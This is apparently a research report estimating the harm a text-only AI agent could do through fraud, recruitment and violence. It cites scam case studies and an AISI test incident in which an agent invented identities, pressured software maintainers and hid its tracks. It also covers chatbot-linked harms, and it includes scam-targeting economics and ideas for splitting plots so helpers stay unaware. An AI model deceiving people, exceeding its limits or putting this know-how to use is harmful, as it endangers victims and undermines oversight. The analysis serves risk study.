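Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or 169,000 a day. A person typing one message a minute for ten hours a day would type 600, so the studio would have needed about 280 typists to match that. That is almost as many people as worked in the Myanmar scam operation that Gressel and colleagues studied.

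OpenAI found a smaller scheme, Operation Date Bait, which targeted men in Indonesia. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* summarises what the company published about it in February 2026. The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a fake dating service, paid to run them on social media, and sent the men who responded to Telegram. There the men received a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers, and wrote reports estimating how much each target would eventually pay.

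| | Dating apps | Operation Date Bait |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Held most of the conversations by itself | Wrote adverts, translated, reported on targets |
| What people did | Made video calls, ran the apps, collected payments | Supervised and staffed the scheme, bought advertising |
| People reached | At least 25,000 in two weeks | Hundreds at a time |
| Losses | No figure published | Thousands of dollars a day, by the scammers' own claim |
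| What the scheme needed besides text | An app that charges its users, and people on video | Paid advertising, and accounts to receive money |

There is no reliable figure for losses from either scheme. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' claim, and the scammers had reason to exaggerate to their bosses. Even $5,000 a day would come to about $1.8 million a year, less than a tenth of what Pathé lost to a few weeks of emails. Nobody has published how many of the 25,000 dating app users paid, or how much. Those who paid were buying coins to keep chatting, so most of them probably lost far less than the victims of a fake investment.

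The dating apps still come closer to a text-only agent than earlier scams did. None of the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described an AI running a whole scam. The romance scam bot in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) generated messages that other scammers used in their own conversations. On the dating apps, Claude conducted the conversations itself. It could only write, and people and other software supplied everything else.

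Claude's safety training did little to prevent this. In nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model stayed in character, because its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, including some where a user disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, the model mentioned the harm in its reasoning but continued. Commercial filters similarly missed the invented romance-baiting conversations.

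AI systems have also helped people recruit and direct others. A China-based operation that monitored Uyghurs used Claude to plan several days of covert approaches to people in Syria. Claude rated how approachable each candidate was, drafted messages in the local dialect, translated replies as they arrived and advised the operator, who apparently spoke no Arabic, on what to write next. Claude refused some of the most serious requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to work for the operation. Islamic State had to match its planners to regions whose languages they spoke, and an AI removes that constraint.

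Other attempts seem to have achieved nothing. OpenAI found accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write to American state officials and policy specialists with offers of consulting work. The operators drew on each person's public background and tried to move the conversation to a video call. Help Net Security reports no evidence that anyone engaged with the messages.

These cases can't show how common such operations are. Anthropic chose its examples because they were notable, and a company sees only what people do with its own models. Criminals who run a downloadable model on their own computers don't appear in anyone's report.

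### An agent that pressured strangers on its own initiative

A person had decided to deceive the victims in the scams, but in July 2026 an AI agent decided on its own to use deception during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies what advanced models can do.

AISI set several models a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs covered by AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

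In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach the data by getting the maintainers of a public software project to accept a harmful change, though the project had nothing to do with the test. It researched the maintainers and invented several identities. One of them proposed the change, and another posed as a separate user who supported it, according to AISI's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. The agent also sent messages to individuals, some meant to win them over and others carrying harmful files.

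*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when someone publicly warned about the code change, the agent complained to a maintainer that the warning was unfair. The agent also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting harm, but thinks that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

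Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. A mistake in the instructions for some runs made the exercise look impossible by permitted means, which may have pushed the agents towards other methods, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it had no system monitoring the runs as they happened. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was the lack of monitoring.

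The agent may have thought that the people were part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic investigated this separately and published their results in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation, where nobody could be hurt. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but less often.

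Constantin reports that the model kept attacking after being told that the targets were real. A mistaken belief that everything was a game therefore can't fully explain what it did. Investigators also have an incomplete picture of its thinking, because they relied partly on summaries by a smaller model. According to The Record, the smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the plan involved social engineering.

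AISI (2026) treats the episode as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect its limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In the replays, newer Claude models began the attack far less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this is because the newer models are better trained or because they are more likely to notice that they are being tested. If they behave well mainly because they recognise a test, they may behave worse in ordinary use.

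These agents could browse the web, open accounts and submit code, so they were far from confined to text. But the pressure on the maintainer consisted of written messages, and a text-only agent at level 2 could have sent similar ones by email. That agent would have needed someone to set up the false accounts and submit the change. The supposed second user was an attempt to win trust, as fraudsters also must, because a person who doubts one stranger may trust two who seem independent.

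The incident is better evidence of what an agent might try than of what it could achieve. Its main target was a specialist who could read and judge the proposed change, much as the practice manager could phone her builder. AISI did not publish how many people received messages, so there is no compliance rate to compare with those from experiments.

A similar case occurred outside a test in February 2026. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI act with little supervision, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published an article attacking him personally to make him reverse the decision (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check how much of this behaviour came from the instructions of the person who set the agent up. The attack required only writing and somewhere to publish it, and it did not get the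 code accepted.

### Hiring people

The best-known story of an AI hiring a person dates from March 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources for itself. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

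A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for GPT-4, though many readers of OpenAI's short description thought the model had done everything alone. The researcher also prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, and it reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the lie. It was therefore very close to being a text-only agent, with a willing assistant who handled the account and the payment.

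Three years later, an agent could hire people itself on RentAHuman, without such an assistant. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site's launch.

Ninety-nine of the tasks came through channels meant for software, but some of these may have been posted by people, who can use the same channels, or by agents following a person's orders. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests automation. The 99 also exclude any tasks that AIs posted through the ordinary website. Workers could not tell whether a customer was an AI, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 customers as human.

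One task posted by software was to bring a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Mehta and Deshkumar present it as an AI's order reaching the physical world with no apparent human review. It seems to be the same task that the legal researcher Krook (2026) quotes in full in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, an agent's request to have a cold Pepsi delivered to "my human David". If so, the recipient was the agent's own user, who probably knew about the task.

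Mehta and Deshkumar each classified the tasks separately and then settled their disagreements. They found six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as another person |
| Scouting and checking facts | 12 | $10 | Photographing a place and recording its location |
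| Fake social media activity | 5 | $1 | Following a page |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a paid link |

The median pay for all 303 tasks was $25, so most kinds of abuse cost less than an ordinary errand. Some of the tasks counted as abusive may not be. Seven of the 12 scouting tasks, for example, paid people to telephone a public library and report what they learned. Such tasks matter to a text-only agent mainly because it can't make phone calls itself. The table adds up to 35 abusive tasks, but a later part of the study counts 51, so the share of tasks that were abusive is uncertain even by the study's own definitions.

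The request for help with passcodes drew 79 applications. An offer of $150 for each verified account at a financial company drew 35. Mehta and Deshkumar regard that offer as an attempt to recruit money mules. Applicants did not necessarily carry out the tasks, however, and some may not have read the descriptions closely.

Few tasks led to a hire. Many customers wanted dozens or hundreds of workers per task, and the 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total. The study's results table gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent, but another passage implies that workers filled 295 places, or 2.4 per cent. The same passage describes 97.4 per cent of tasks as at least partly filled, a figure apparently reached by dividing the 295 places by the number of tasks. Customers had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no recorded worker, so the customers may have got the work free. One researcher applied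 for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent proof, but the customer never accepted the application or paid.

Wired reporter Reece Rogers had a similar experience that month. Rogers asked for $20 an hour, then $5, but got no offers. Rogers instead applied for tasks, which turned out to be largely publicity for AI companies, and earned nothing from them. Both accounts date from the site's first weeks, so they can't show how well it works now.

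A site like this would give a level 3 agent a pool of willing workers and a way to pay them, which is much of what Russia's handlers had to assemble for themselves on Telegram. But Mehta and Deshkumar describe no task that asked for arson or violence, and more than 90 per cent of the tasks could be done remotely. The site is public, and seven simple rules, such as flagging any mention of creating accounts, would have caught all 51 abusive tasks with one false alarm. The researchers wrote those rules after labelling the same tasks, so the rules would probably catch fewer new abusive tasks, especially once customers learned to reword their requests.

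### Workers who do not know the purpose

Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an "innocent agent" and not guilty. The law treats the person who used them as having committed the crime directly. In a sixteenth-century case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of murder.

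Krook considers a case in which an AI takes the husband's place. A court cannot convict the AI, because software has no legal personality and no guilty mind in the legal sense. The worker did not know about the crime. The user may have asked only for something lawful, such as making money, and the developer may not have foreseen what the AI would do. A serious crime could therefore occur without anyone being guilty of it.

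Krook gives an example, much like JURIST's stalking errands, of an AI that plans a terrorist attack and hires separate people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big sporting event will be held and get tickets. But none of these people builds a bomb or takes it to the event. An agent can divide the preparations for a violent crime among several people, but somebody usually has to commit a plainly criminal final act. Fraud is easier to divide because the last step may be an ordinary bank transfer.

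The legal gap lies in cases where the user is unknown or never intended a crime, so it is narrower than Krook's count suggests. Krook sets out five scenarios with four parties in each (the user, the AI, the developer and the worker) and finds one party clearly liable, ten who might be liable and nine who would not be. The AI accounts for five of the nine, because the law could not punish it in any scenario. A prosecutor also needs only one guilty person, and a user who orders the crime is guilty even if the worker and the developer are innocent.

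Ignorance does not always protect workers from criminal liability. Krook notes that someone who suspects a crime and chooses not to ask may still be guilty. The men who burned the London warehouses did not know whom they were working for, but they were convicted because they knew they were committing arson.

A text-only agent can find an unwitting worker much more easily than a saboteur, because almost anyone might agree to photograph a street for $10. Krook proposes making workers liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they intended no crime. This would give workers a reason to ask what a task is for, though an agent could lie to them.

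### Harm to people who use chatbots

An AI can contribute to harm without hiring anyone or sending the first message. Most chatbots work at level 1, and some of the people who contact them are ill, isolated or planning violence.

The clearest court finding concerns Jaswant Singh Chail, a young Englishman with a mental illness. In December 2021 he created a companion called Sarai on Replika, a chatbot app. He told it that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise", and when he doubted that he could reach her, it assured him that he could. On Christmas Day he climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and police arrested him (Krook mistakenly gives the location as Buckingham Palace).

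The judge who sentenced Chail in 2023 found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for what he did. But Chail already had the idea, and had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The chatbot, like most of the Islamic State planners, encouraged someone who was already inclined to act, but unlike them it had no aim of its own and seems simply to have agreed with whatever he wrote.

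The best-known lawsuits concern suicide and consist mostly of allegations. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of these chatbots drew him into an intense relationship and asked him to "come home" to it shortly before he died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

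In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he got around its safeguards, and that he had thought about suicide long before he used it. Both sides rely on the same chat logs, which can't show what he would have done without the chatbot.

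Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California that November. Four concern suicides, and in the other three, users say that ChatGPT fed their delusions or drove them to a breakdown. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his false belief that people around him, including his mother, were conspiring against him. The chatbot's role in the killing is disputed.

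Accounts of such cases can overstate the evidence. Krook writes that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to kill his parents for limiting his screen time. The claim comes from a 2024 lawsuit by two Texas families against Character.AI. The suit quotes the chatbot as saying it could understand a little why some children kill their parents. That was an appalling message to send to an angry 17-year-old, but it was not an instruction, and he did not kill anyone.

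OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many people have suicidal thoughts and some will mention them to a chatbot, as they would to a friend or a helpline.

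There is less evidence about whether chatbots cause or worsen such problems. In 2025, psychiatrists at King's College London reviewed more than a dozen reported cases of delusions linked to chatbots and suggested that a chatbot that tends to agree with users may reinforce false beliefs in already vulnerable people. Cases that reach the press can't show how often this happens. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation but did not control how much they chatted, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

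Research on violence has mainly tested whether chatbots will help attackers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN posed as users planning attacks and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their replies, according to Krook. Some real attackers have asked for such help. The soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. As with the bomb manual Hussain sent to a British driver, such information is only part of what an attacker needs, and much of it is available elsewhere.

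None of these chatbots was trying to hurt its users, and their developers had trained them to avoid it. An agent that was trying to cause harm could pick out the most vulnerable people who wrote to it and talk to them for months, as members of 764 do with their victims. Researchers cannot ethically measure how often that would succeed. A level 1 agent could not search for victims, but it would hardly need to if it had as many users as ChatGPT.

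## An estimate of the damage

A text-only agent that defrauded people would cause a yearly loss of:

*conversations started × share who engage × share who pay × loss per payer × share neither stopped nor recovered*

A conversation starts when the agent first messages someone. A person counts as engaged if they reply and keep talking, and as a payer if they try to send money. The loss per payer has to be a mean because the total depends heavily on the few people who lose very large sums. The last term removes payments that somebody blocks or recovers.

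### How often people respond

In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to lead to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. Over 26 days, the computers tried to send 348 million emails advertising an online pharmacy, and mail servers accepted about a quarter of them. The emails led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempts to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million emails. About one in 265,000 emails offering an electronic postcard got someone to run a program that would have infected their computer if the scientists had not replaced it.

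The 28 orders would have brought in about $2,700. Sending that many emails at the market price of the time would have cost more than $25,000, so the scientists suspected that the spammers owned the network. They also warned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

More recent scams succeed more often. *Give and Take* (Liu, Kappos and colleagues, 2024) studied scams that promise to double any cryptocurrency people send. About 4 in 100,000 views of a scam livestream produced a victim, as did 1 in 1,000 scam tweets, though many people may see one tweet. These scams don't involve a conversation, so their success rates provide little evidence of what weeks of friendly messages could achieve.

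For *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency and contacted 644 older Americans about a supposed problem with their benefits. Sixteen per cent engaged without scepticism, but mainly by phone. Of the 223 people who also got emails, 8 (3.6 per cent) clicked on the link.

The highest rates come from people who had reported a scam. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 of them in the United States and Canada. Among those contacted by email, 42 per cent engaged with the scammer and 13 per cent lost money. The rates are far lower among the general public, because people who delete a scam email rarely report it.

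### Values for the formula

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who engage | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |
| Share of those who pay | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| Loss per payer | $2,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Share neither stopped nor recovered | 50% | 80% | 95% |

The high value for engagement is the click rate on personalised AI emails at the German university. The middle value is a guess, set below the 3.6 per cent in Yu and colleagues' experiment because keeping up a conversation takes more effort than clicking a link.

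The share who pay is the least well-supported number in the table. About 0.3 per cent of visitors to the fake pharmacy tried to buy something, while 31 per cent of survey respondents who engaged with a scam email lost money. The middle value of 1 per cent is a guess between the two. If 2 per cent of people engage and 1 per cent of those pay, one person in 5,000 pays, compared with one payment per 25,000 livestream views.

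Estimates of the loss per payer vary with the type of scam and who reports it. According to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*, the median loss reported to the FTC was $1,000 for scams that began with a text message and $300 for those that began on social media. But the mean loss for social media scams was more than $10,000, based on $2.05 billion in losses across 197,776 reports. For romance scams, the FTC (2026) gives a loss of $2,020 per person, while *New Report*, a summary of complaints to the website Fraud.org, gives a median of $15,000. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, from the same site, gives a median of $30,000 for cryptocurrency and investment schemes. The site's figures may not be typical, since the National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026) analyses only 1,376 complaints and warns that they are not representative. The high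 value of $40,000 is roughly the FBI's mean for romance fraud.

Banks and shops stop some payments to scammers. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, 20 per cent of those who engaged with a scam said that an organisation had tried to intervene, and about half of these people avoided a loss. British victims of investment scams got back 48 per cent of their money in 2025, whereas the FBI recovered the equivalent of about 3 per cent of reported American losses. The middle estimate is that 80 per cent of the money stays lost. It is closer to the American figure because a refund from the victim's own bank only moves the loss to the bank.

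With the middle values, each conversation the agent starts costs recipients an average of $1.60. Multiplying the four low values gives 1 cent and multiplying the four high values gives $190, but the average would be that extreme only if all four middle values were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of 11 cents to $24, a factor of about 15 either way.

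### Why scammers look for the gullible

The share who pay depends partly on whom the scammer chooses to pursue. The computer scientist Cormac Herley treats this choice as a sorting problem in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* Only some people would eventually pay, but the scammer can't tell in advance who they are, and every conversation with someone who never pays wastes effort. Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* (2012) explains that an absurd story drives away everyone except the most gullible, who are worth the scammer's time.

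The logic fits in one formula. Suppose a scammer can reach *N* people, of whom a share *d* would pay. A payer brings in *G*, and each failed conversation costs *C*. If the scammer pursues a share *t* of the would-be payers and a share *f* of everyone else, the profit is:

*N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]*

Suppose 100 of 100,000 people would pay $2,000 each. An absurd email gets replies from 50 of those 100 and from 500 people who would not pay. The table compares pursuing everyone with pursuing only those who reply, both when a human handles each conversation, which is expensive, and when the conversation is automated, which is cheap.

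| | A failed conversation costs $20 | A failed conversation costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue everyone | Loss of $1.8 million | Profit of $190,000 |
| Pursue only those who answer the absurd email | Profit of $90,000 | Profit of $100,000 |

If pursuing each person who replies costs $20, the scammer should prefer the absurd email, even though it loses half of the possible victims. Bitdefender quotes Herley as saying that more believable wording would get more replies, including from people who would pay, but less profit. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the absurd email reduces profit, because it becomes worth pursuing anyone with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying, instead of about 1 in 100.

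An agent that can hold conversations cheaply could therefore put many more people at risk, including those whom romance-baiting workers now drop because they rarely reply or keep expressing doubts.

An agent may also ease a problem that Herley describes. When potential victims are rare, a scammer has to identify them very accurately, but can learn to do so only by finding many of them. If the share of potential victims falls to a tenth of its former level, the number found can therefore fall to a thousandth. An agent that can keep going after millions of failures would gain the experience that a human scammer cannot.

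Two things limit this argument. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI in 2025, according to Gressel and colleagues, although AI prices have been falling. A failed conversation also risks more than wasted labour, because a doubtful person is more likely to report the account, and losing it ends the agent's conversations with everyone else on it.

### Three agents of different sizes

A scam worker might hold 24 conversations at once, each lasting two weeks on average, since most people drop out quickly and a few stay for months. Both numbers are guesses. At that rate, the worker would have to write to 30,000 people a year, or about 80 a day, to find the roughly 600 who engage.

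| | One person's pace | A thousand at once | A million at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations started in a year | 30,000 | 1.25 million | 1.25 billion |
| People who engage | 600 | 25,000 | 25 million |
| People who pay | 6 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Yearly loss, if growth is proportional | $48,000 | $2 million | $2 billion |
| Range | $3,000–$700,000 | $130,000–$30 million | $130 million–$30 billion |

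All three are level 2 agents. A level 1 agent with hundreds of millions of users would start with people who already trusted it, so the formula's low engagement rates would not apply.

The human scam industry provides a rough check on this estimate. Researchers traced about $18 billion a year to romance-baiting, and UN estimates from 2023 suggest that criminals were forcing at least 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia to run online scams. That is about $82,000 a year per worker, less than twice the $48,000 in the table. The match is partly luck, because some of those workers run other kinds of scams, other countries also have scam compounds, and the traced money may include the proceeds of other crimes.

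If each of the 220,000 workers holds 24 conversations at once, the compounds already hold about 5 million. The largest agent, with a million, would be about a fifth of the size of the existing industry.

### Where growth slows down

The table assumes that an agent with a thousand times as many conversations takes a thousand times as much money. Several bottlenecks make this unlikely for the largest agent.

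**The pool of victims.** The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so an agent that wrote only to them would contact each one between four and five times a year. The easiest victims would pay early, and later messages would reach people who had already refused or already lost their savings. Suppose that half a million people could fall for this kind of approach in a given year, which is a guess. If messages reach them at random, the number who pay is:

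*500,000 × (1 − e^(−n/500,000))*

Here *n* is the number of people who would pay if the pool never shrank. For the largest agent, *n* is 250,000, and the formula gives about 197,000 payers. Sending ten times as many messages would raise that to only 497,000. An agent that wrote to people in many countries would reach this limit later.

**Money mules and laundering.** The largest agent's victims would send $2.5 billion a year before any recoveries. Assuming, as another guess, that a bank account can receive $50,000 before the bank closes it, the agent would need 50,000 accounts a year and people to open them. The middle agent would need 50 accounts. Cryptocurrency reduces the number of accounts needed, because one address can receive money from many victims, but a person still has to convert the proceeds into ordinary currency. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates consider laundering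 too important to automate. An agent whose only goal was to make people poorer could skip laundering.

**Blocked accounts.** Sending first messages to strangers also uses up accounts. In the compounds, a social media profile set up with someone's identity documents costs $70 to $100. If each profile can contact 500 people before the platform closes it, the largest agent would need 2.5 million profiles a year, which would cost $175 million to $250 million. If platforms closed profiles after 50 first messages, the profiles would cost about as much as the fraud brings in. A level 2 agent can't buy profiles, so it would need a partner to buy them.

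Platforms do block accounts on this scale. Meta said that WhatsApp had banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025. But the scams continued, so criminals can evidently replace accounts in large numbers. Storm's spammers also kept going even though 81 per cent of the computers that reported on their deliveries were on a blacklist.

**Competition.** Other scammers write to the same people, so some of the agent's victims would have lost their savings to someone else that year. Each scam attempt that people recognise also makes the next one less likely to work. Police remove few of these competitors. Fewer than 0.05 per cent of perpetrators are ever caught, according to an estimate cited by Gressel and colleagues.

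These limits hardly matter for the middle agent, but the shrinking pool cuts the largest agent's loss by about a fifth. A shortage of money mules and accounts might halve what remains, though this is only a guess. With both reductions, the largest agent causes a yearly loss of about $800 million, with a range from $50 million to $12 billion.

### Total damage and added damage

Some of that $800 million would have gone to human scammers anyway. If a quarter of the agent's victims would otherwise have lost a similar sum to someone else, the added damage is $600 million. That fraction could be much higher if scam syndicates used the agent to replace their own workers. They would have lower costs but the same victims, so the added damage could be small even if the total attributed to AI were huge.

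An additional $600 million in damage would be hard to see in the statistics. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26 per cent in 2025, according to ASIS International, and that increase was about seven times as large.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built this distinction into nine models of computer crime. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They used past cases and statistics to estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then estimated how the factors change as AI scores higher on tests of hacking skill. Nine security experts supplied estimates for one of the crime models, and language models playing experts supplied estimates for all nine crime models.

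In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time raised the expected damage. No single factor explained the increase. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. The same is probably true of fraud, since the number of conversations can vary a millionfold while the share that succeed can't exceed 100 per cent.

In the model closest to the dental practice example, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 redirects a company's invoice payments. That model can't simply replace the estimate here, because the criminal gets into the victim's inbox and alters a real invoice. Murray and colleagues also had no suitable test of social engineering, so they used AI's hacking ability to infer how much it would help with deception. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

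### Violence

The yearly harm from violence is *attempts per year × completion rate × harm per completed act*. These inputs are much less reliable than those for fraud because they come from a few dozen plots and a partial record of sabotage.

Of the 26 European and American plots that may have involved an Islamic State planner, 12 per cent were completed. The completed attacks killed an average of 2.7 people each, or 0.3 per attempt. Adding the Berlin and Stockholm attacks raises the completion rate to 18 per cent and the average to five deaths per completed attack, or 0.9 per attempt, which is an inflated figure.

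The number of attempts is mostly a guess. About a dozen English-speaking planners were behind most of the eight American plots recorded over three years, or roughly one plot for every four or five years of a planner's work. The planners also directed people in other countries, so one attempt a year seems reasonable for an agent working at one person's pace. At that rate, the agent would cause between 0.3 and 0.9 deaths a year.

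If plots increased in proportion to conversations, an agent with a thousand conversations would produce about 42 plots a year, compared with about nine for all the planners in the 26 cases together. But the agent would probably run out of sympathisers willing to kill well before it reached the limit of its ability to hold conversations. If that shortage limits it to between 10 and 50 plots a year, they would cause 3 to 45 deaths, and an agent with a million conversations would cause few more. One unusually deadly attack could kill more than 45 people. These totals also include attacks that would have happened without the agent.

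Hired attackers complete their tasks more often but usually do less harm. The recorded completion rate for sabotage linked to Russia is 81 per cent, but 70 per cent is a better guess because some foiled plots may have been kept secret. If one completed act in ten does £1 million of damage, a little less than the London fire did, and the rest do almost none, the mean is about £100,000 per completed act.

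Russia's campaign averaged about 38 incidents a year. A level 3 agent that matched it would destroy property worth about £2.7 million a year, and one that ran ten such campaigns would destroy £27 million. The largest fraud agent would do far more financial damage than either. But property damage is a poor measure of the harm from sabotage that closes a railway or nearly derails a train. The estimate also leaves out deaths, because we can't estimate a death rate from the known cases.

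The estimate also leaves out suicides after blackmail, which could outnumber the deaths from directed attacks. But the American rate of about one known suicide for every 630 known victims of sextortion can't be used to estimate these deaths, because a text-only agent would have no real images.

### Catastrophe

None of these calculations can be extended to a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills at least a million people, because small frauds or stabbings do not add up to one, however many there are. A catastrophe would require a different kind of act, and whether an agent could cause one depends on how many people would have to help, what they would need to know and how long they would have to keep quiet.

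Murray and colleagues give some idea of the people and money needed for computer attacks, even below this level. Their ransomware models assume about ten experienced professionals with a budget of around $1 million. In their most destructive model, the leading state hacking organisations cut the power to about a million customers of an American electricity company. Physical weapons have been difficult too. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own buildings, and its members met in person. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, and its attempts to use biological weapons apparently killed nobody.

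A plan gets harder to keep secret with every person involved. If each participant has a 10 per cent chance of going to the police, a plan with ten people stays secret 35 per cent of the time, and a plan with 50 people 0.5 per cent of the time. An agent can replace someone who refuses, but it can't undo a report to the police.

Splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces, like the stalking errands in JURIST's example, could change this, because people who don't know about a plan can't report it. If each person's chance of reporting falls to 1 per cent, a plan involving 50 people stays secret about 60 per cent of the time.

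The main disagreement is over whether a catastrophe could be divided so neatly. Somebody usually has to put the pieces together, and that person needs skill and is likely to realise what the pieces are for. Suppliers of dangerous materials may ask questions that a hired stranger can't answer. The agent also sees only what people write to it, so it can't easily tell whether a worker did a delicate job properly. But human plotters rarely had the patience or money to divide a project among hundreds of strangers and check each piece against the others. An AI with expert knowledge might also supply much of the skill its helpers lack.

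An agent might cause a catastrophe without a conspiracy. It could mislead one person with exceptional power, such as a head of government during a military crisis, or give bad advice that millions of people follow because they trust the agent. It could also persuade a single engineer to run its code or connect it to other machines, in which case it would no longer be confined to text and the limits described here would no longer apply.

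Past cases are weak evidence of how likely any of this is. If something has never happened in *n* independent attempts, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance per attempt is below about 3/*n*. None of the 28 terrorist plots and 151 acts of sabotage was a catastrophe, so the limit is 1.7 per cent. Even that limit relies too heavily on these cases, because almost none of these people were trying to kill a million others, and an AI may be able to do things that their handlers could not.

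There seems to be no published estimate for a text-only agent, and the nearest figures cover AI in general. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of about 2 per cent that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. AI experts gave 12 per cent. The two groups debated for months but their estimates hardly moved closer together, which suggests that they disagreed about more than the available facts. The chance should be lower for a text-only agent than for AI in general, but nobody has good grounds for saying how much lower.

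## What the evidence means for containment and access control

People who limit an AI to text usually assume that an AI without tools can do little harm. The Oracle AI proposal rests on this assumption. The best argument for the assumption is that an agent without tools has no money to spend, has to wait for people to answer, and needs a person to carry out every harmful act, who might refuse.

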